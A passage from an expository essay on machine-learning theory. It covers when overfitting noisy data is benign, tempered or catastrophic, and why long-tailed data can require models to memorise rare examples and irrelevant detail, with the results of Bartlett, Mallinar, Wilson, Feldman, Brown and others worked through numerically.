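A learner given only the ten features that matter would have an error of 0.010. With a million weak features, fitting the training data exactly adds almost no error.

Each example's million weak values form a pattern that hardly resembles any other example's. The squared length of the pattern is about 10, so the learner can correct an error of 1 on that example by adding a tenth of its pattern to the weights. The dot product of a new example's pattern with the stored one is only about 0.01, so the correction shifts the new prediction by about 0.001. The shifts from all 1,000 examples have random signs, so together they come to only about 0.03, which adds about 0.001 to the squared error.

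The general condition uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the inputs along their main directions, from largest to smallest. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks, which measure how many directions remain after the first k:

rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks simply count the remaining directions. If each variance is half the one before, rₖ is 2 and Rₖ is 3 however many directions there are. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a constant multiple of the number of examples, n. Up to constants, fitting the noise then costs

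(noise variance) × (k*/n + n/R_k*)

Overfitting is benign when three ratios approach zero as n grows:

- r₀/n, so the total variance is small enough for the examples to reveal the signal;
- k*/n, so there are few strong directions to estimate;
- n/R_k*, so the weak directions greatly outnumber the examples and have fairly similar variances.

In the example, r₀ is 20, k* is 10 and R_k* is the number of weak features. The first condition fails if the million weak features have a total variance of 10,000. The fit then recovers only about 9% of each true weight, because the weak features absorb most of the signal along with the noise.

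Benign overfitting requires narrow conditions when the inputs have infinitely many directions with fixed variances. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the variances fall as 1/k^α, apart from a logarithmic factor, it occurs only when α is exactly 1 and the logarithmic factor is just large enough to keep the total variance finite. It is much more common in finite spaces whose dimension grows faster than n. In one of their cases, the data are nearly low-dimensional because the variances fall exponentially, but every coordinate also has a little independent noise. Overfitting is then benign if the dimension is much larger than n and the total added noise is small compared with n, though not exponentially small. The input noise adds directions that the learner can use to fit the noise in the answers. A learner that first projected the data onto the strong directions could not fit every answer.

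The theorem covers linear models whose inputs have independent components along their principal directions. Bartlett and colleagues point out that very wide networks violate this independence assumption, even though they behave almost linearly during training. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that some kinds of fitting, including the fit that minimises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, can be benign for Gaussian data but not for other data, or the reverse.

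### Whether the noise is discarded in effect

A defender of the claim can reply that the learner did discard the noise, because the noise in the weights hardly affects new predictions. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, a survey of the theory, provide the mathematics for this reply. In the cases of benign overfitting that they review, the fitted rule is a sum of two parts,

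prediction = simple part + spiky part

The prediction rule's simple part predicts well on its own. Its spiky part makes the rule fit every training answer exactly and has little effect elsewhere. Deep networks may divide in a similar way, but this is a conjecture.

Fitting noise can be harmless even with only one input feature. In one such case, the learner predicts a weighted average of nearby training answers, and an example's weight grows without limit as the distance to it shrinks to zero. At a training input, that example outweighs all the others, so the prediction equals its noisy answer. A short distance away, no single example dominates, and the prediction averages several answers. With a suitable choice of weights, this rule fits every training example exactly, and its error on smooth functions still shrinks with more data at the best possible rate.

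When a model fits noise harmlessly, the noise has little influence on new predictions, but that is almost what good prediction means. The error beyond the unavoidable noise includes the effect of training noise on new predictions, so a model with little excess error must have kept that effect small. Saying that the noise has little influence therefore restates that the model generalises, without explaining why. The model also still stores the information about the noise, since anyone with the weights and the training inputs can calculate every noisy answer exactly.

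Benign overfitting concerns errors in the recorded answers, whether measurement errors or wrong labels, and compression of the weights. For this kind of noise and compression, it refutes the stronger reading of the claim, because a model can keep all the noise in its weights and still generalise. It does not refute the weaker reading, because the learner that used only the ten strong features did slightly better.

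### Real networks pay for the noise they fit

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three outcomes of overfitting noisy data as the number of examples approaches infinity. Overfitting is benign if the error falls to the best possible level, tempered if the error settles somewhat above that level, and catastrophic if predictions become no better than guessing or the error grows without limit.

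Joining neighbouring points with straight segments is tempered, and passing one polynomial through every point is catastrophic, consistent with the results for the six readings in the first section. Copying the label of the nearest example is also tempered. If 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a copied label is wrong 10% of the time, however dense the examples become. Taking a majority vote among the nearest neighbours is benign if the number of neighbours grows slowly with the dataset, because correct labels then outnumber wrong ones.

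To see which kind of overfitting deep networks show, Mallinar and colleagues trained an image network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They flipped varying shares of the labels and trained until the network fitted every label. More flipped labels led to more errors on new images, and adding data did not eliminate the extra errors. When training stopped early, the networks were benign. On handwritten digits, one network design was benign after a single pass through the data and tempered when training continued to a perfect fit.

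This supports the weaker reading for wrong labels, because networks that ignored them predicted better. Mallinar and colleagues disagree with Bartlett and colleagues mostly because they study a different setting. Many proofs of benign overfitting assume that the dimension exceeds the number of examples, whereas Mallinar and colleagues hold the dimension fixed and increase the data. The results become closer as the dimension d grows, because the lasting excess error that Mallinar and colleagues found shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d for two common kinds of smooth fit.

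### Soft preferences for simple solutions

Wilson argues that none of this is specific to neural networks. A model flexible enough to fit anything can still generalise if it prefers simple solutions among those that fit the data. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard restriction on which functions the model can represent.

His running example is a polynomial of high degree whose training loss includes a penalty

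γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + …

with γ greater than 1, where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. If γ is 10, a cubic coefficient costs 100 times as much as a linear coefficient of the same size. The model fits a straight line when the data follow one and uses higher powers only when the data demand them. Wilson compared plain polynomials of degree 2 and 15 with a penalised polynomial of degree 15 on three problems of differing complexity. The penalised one was as good as or better than the others at every size of training set. A penalised polynomial of degree 150 described both simple and complicated patterns well, and also fitted pure noise perfectly.

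Wilson uses "benign overfitting" more loosely than Bartlett and colleagues, to mean that a model can fit noise and still generalise on structured data. This definition covers the experiment in which networks fitted random labels as readily as true ones. It does not require predictions to stay near the best possible when the training data contain noise. When Wilson fitted a Gaussian process (a very flexible statistical model) to CIFAR-10 with some labels altered, the model made no training errors, but its accuracy on new images declined steadily as the share of altered labels rose. Mallinar and colleagues would class this as tempered overfitting.

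Wilson's explanation of good generalisation still depends on compression, because it relies on the Occam bound, which favours models with short descriptions however many weights they have. Wilson reports that larger trained networks often compress to smaller files than smaller ones do, and suggests that simple solutions take up a larger share of the possible weight settings as networks grow. In one experiment he cites, networks whose weights were drawn at random until the training loss was low generalised competitively with normally trained ones. If so, the preference for simplicity comes partly from the network itself, not only from the training method.

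The same bound is less useful when the model fits wrong labels exactly. Suppose 10% of a million yes-or-no labels are wrong at random. Recording which ones are wrong takes about 469,000 bits, and any model that reproduces them all must contain that information. The Occam bound then allows an error rate of up to about 40% on new labels, while a benignly overfitting model would have an error rate of about 10%, the share of wrong labels. The bound shows that the model beats guessing, but not that its overfitting is harmless.

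A soft preference also differs from lossy compression because it discards nothing before training. If the loss requires an exact fit, the penalised polynomial keeps the noise too. The penalty only selects the simplest description that fits as closely as the loss requires.

### The long tail

Feldman and Zhang, whose experiments are described below, object that the results on benign overfitting do not explain why anyone would want to fit noise, because under the same conditions some standard method that does not fit the training data exactly predicts just as well. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives a reason why exact fitting can be better.

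Many datasets consist of a few common subgroups and a long tail of rare ones. A collection of bird photographs may contain hundreds of sparrows on branches and one heron seen from below in flight. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subgroups and assumes that a learner cannot reliably label a subgroup until it has seen at least one member.

Suppose a sample of 1,000 photographs contains 100 subgroups that appear exactly once. Fifty of these subgroups each make up a thousandth of all photographs, and the other 50 are so rare that they will almost never appear again. If a learner would otherwise get the first 50 subgroups wrong, memorising their labels raises its accuracy on new photographs by 5 percentage points. Memorising the other 50 labels adds almost nothing. But one photograph from each subgroup isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds, so the learner must memorise all 100 labels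 to guarantee the 5-point gain.

Feldman's theorem makes this exact:

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples that the learner gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average population share of a subgroup that appears exactly once in the sample. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup, and τ₁ is at least 0.47/50,000. In a problem with ten equally common classes, the best learner has an error of about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

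Feldman distinguishes memorising from ordinary fitting by comparing how likely a model is to give example i its recorded label when trained with and without that example. If the probability is much higher with the example, the model has memorised the label, because it could not reliably predict that label from the other examples.

The same argument applies to wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its kind, its recorded label is the best guess as long as most labels are right, so the learner should memorise it even though some of these labels are wrong. If a mislabelled example belongs to a large subgroup, the other labels reveal the error, and memorising it is unnecessary and may do harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, adds that memorising can lower accuracy when the error rate is high, and that it is unclear how far the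 theorems apply to typical datasets.

Single examples that help to predict new cases are not noise in this subject's sense. But the learner cannot tell them from useless single examples and some wrong labels, so it has to keep those too. Feldman's result therefore applies to wrong labels and accidents of sampling, and the weights hold the information about them. For long-tailed data, the result contradicts even the weaker reading, because a learner that discards these details predicts worse.

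### Measuring the cost of forgetting

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the argument on images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Measuring memorisation directly would take millions of training runs, so they trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The 0.8-point difference is modest, but the images with high scores included mislabelled ones and outliers, which might be expected to help accuracy less than random images do.

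Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which memorising one training image clearly helped networks classify one test image of the same class. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 test images. They then retrained networks 100 times without the training images in these pairs, about 2% of the training set.

| Test images | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy without the paired ones |
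|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

Nearly all of the overall loss came from the 888 images, and 774 of them depended strongly on only one training image, as the long-tail argument predicts. Part of the effect comes from how people collected the data, however, because the pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from one series. More than 80% of the pairs had weaker influence, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes. The experiment also removes the influential training images altogether, so it measures what they are worth to a learner that is free to memorise, not how well a learner could use them without memorising.

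The networks memorised mainly in the layers before the last. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a trained network, 38 images in CIFAR-100 had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Memorisation mattered much less on handwritten digits, where examples are plentiful and vary little.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found support for Feldman's theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare features can also help a model handle new combinations of them. Feldman cites networks trained under differential privacy, which strictly limits how much any one example can influence the trained model. On a collection of house-number photographs, these networks reached 82.7% accuracy, against 92.8% without the limit. The methods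 that enforce privacy also disturb training in other ways, so reduced memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

### Problems that require storing irrelevant detail

Feldman's learner has to remember labels. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) prove in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some problems the learner must also remember most of the input, including parts irrelevant to the task.

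In one construction, each example is a string of d binary digits and belongs to one of many groups. Each group has a small set of positions, unknown to the learner, where all its members have the same digits. The other digits are independent and uniformly random. The learner is trained on labelled examples and must identify the group of a new string.

Suppose there are 1,000 groups of strings, each string has 10,000 binary digits, each group has about 600 fixed positions, and the learner has one example from each group. A new string agrees with an unrelated example at about 5,000 positions, give or take 50. It agrees with the example from its own group at about 5,300, because they share 600 digits and match by chance on half of the other 9,400. The best match among the 999 unrelated examples usually agrees at about 5,160, so choosing the closest stored example gives the right group more than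 99% of the time.

About 94% of the stored digits are irrelevant, but with one example per group the learner cannot tell which, because every position is equally likely to be fixed. If the learner saves space by keeping a random quarter of the positions, the correct group matches in about 75 more positions than the average unrelated group. The best-matching of the 999 unrelated groups exceeds that average by about 80, so the learner is wrong more than half the time.

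The theorem covers every learning method, however clever its way of shortening the data. For a learner whose error is within a small constant of the best possible,

I(X; M | P) ≥ (a constant) × n × d

where X is the training set of n examples, M is the trained model and P is the true source. The information is conditional on P, so it excludes everything the model has learned about the source and counts only what is peculiar to the sample. In the example, someone who knew the secret positions could write an accurate model in far fewer bits, by listing a few fixed positions for each group. A learner with one example per group cannot find that short model.

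Brown and colleagues' other construction resembles predicting the next word. Each group has a secret string, each example is a slightly corrupted beginning of that string, and the task is to predict the next digit. A new example may stop anywhere, so the learner might need any digit it has dropped. Brown and colleagues prove that an accurate model for this task must encode nearly all the information in a large share of its examples, including the corrupted digits. They also trained simple classifiers and neural networks on artificial data from the first task and attacked them by querying their predictions. The attacks recovered, on average, over 97% of the digits in examples that were the only ones from their group.

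Both proofs depend on many groups having only one example in the training data. If all groups are equally common and there are as many examples as groups, about 37% of the examples are the only one from their group. The need to memorise fades once there is enough data to see each group several times. The proofs also assume that the groups are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a considerable simplification for images or language, though they expect weaker versions to hold without it.

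The random digits are real variation that is irrelevant to the task, like the lighting in a photograph. Earlier work on reversible networks showed that representations can keep this kind of variation without harm. Here the weights have to keep it, and a learner that discards it loses accuracy. Both readings of the claim fail for such problems. Brown and colleagues connect this to the information bottleneck, under which a learner would keep only the information the data contain about their source. Their theorem limits how closely an accurate learner can approach that ideal.

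### How more data reduces the need

*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) calculates how fast the need to memorise decreases. In the problems it studies, a classifier must decide whether a point belongs to a cluster or to a background distribution, given n examples from the cluster.

Processing data can never add information about its source. In some cases, each step loses at least a fixed proportion of that information, a result called a strong data processing inequality. A new point is connected to the model only through the training data. If at most a fraction ρ of the model's information about its training data can concern the new point, and accurate classification needs about one bit about that point, then the model must hold at least about 1/ρ bits about the training data. Feldman and colleagues then subtract the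 information about the cluster itself, leaving only excess memorisation.

| Kind of cluster | Excess memorisation, apart from constants and logarithms | With d = 1,000,000 and n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud with a shifted centre | d/n | 100,000 bits |
| Strings with a few fixed digits, as in Brown and colleagues | d/2²ⁿ | about 1 bit |

The second row falls quickly because comparing examples reveals which positions are irrelevant. If two strings from one cluster differ at a position, that position isn't fixed, so each additional example rules out about half of the remaining random positions and roughly doubles the share of fixed positions among those left. The number of positions needed for a reliable match is inversely proportional to the square of that share, so each example cuts it about fourfold. In a Gaussian cloud no coordinate is entirely irrelevant, so extra examples only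 average the noise away gradually. Simple algorithms come close to both limits, so a learner in these problems can reduce memorisation only by using more data or accepting more errors.

Feldman and colleagues suggest that language models face many such problems at once, because passages with similar meanings form clusters and many clusters have few examples. In a mixture of clusters, those with the fewest examples contribute most to the total memorised.

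### Memorising which examples were in the sample

Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, study how much a trained model reveals about which examples it learned from. They consider problems in which the loss is a convex function of the weights, so training cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. They imagine drawing examples in pairs and tossing a coin to decide which member of each pair enters the training set. The measure is how many bits of information the trained model reveals about the coin tosses to someone who can see all the pairs. Each training example counts for at most one bit, however large it is, so a high total means the model has memorised many examples.

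In the hard problem, every data point has d coordinates, each equal to plus or minus 1/√d, and the learner must find the direction in which the points lean on average. Suppose d is a million, the learner has 100 points, and the true average has length 0.1. A natural method is to average the points and scale the result to length 1. The overlap between this answer and another point is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For a new point, it is about 0.07, give or take 0.001. For a training point, it is about 0.14, because that point contributed to the average. Anyone who knows the source can therefore tell training points from new ones with near certainty.

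Attias and colleagues prove that for every learner that comes within ε of the best possible loss, some data source makes the trained model reveal at least a constant times 1/ε² bits about its training set. Learning to that accuracy takes about 1/ε² examples, so a learner that uses no more data than it needs must memorise a fixed fraction of them. For more sharply curved losses, the number of bits and the number of examples both fall to about 1/ε. Extra data reduces the fraction memorised but not the minimum number of bits, provided d is much larger than the square of the number of examples.

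In this case the model's weights store the fourth kind of noise, the accidents of which examples were in the sample. The learner must keep this noise to stay accurate, but it can still generalise well. The standard bound based on this measure limits the gap between training and test error to about the square root of the ratio of revealed bits to n. For these learners the bound is a constant that does not shrink with ε, even though they have learned the task.

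Yes-or-no rules of limited complexity have small compression schemes. For example, four stored examples were enough to rebuild a rectangle from a sample of any size. But Attias and colleagues also prove that, for the hard convex problem, any scheme that learns from close to the minimum number of examples must keep a constant share of them, so it cannot be small.
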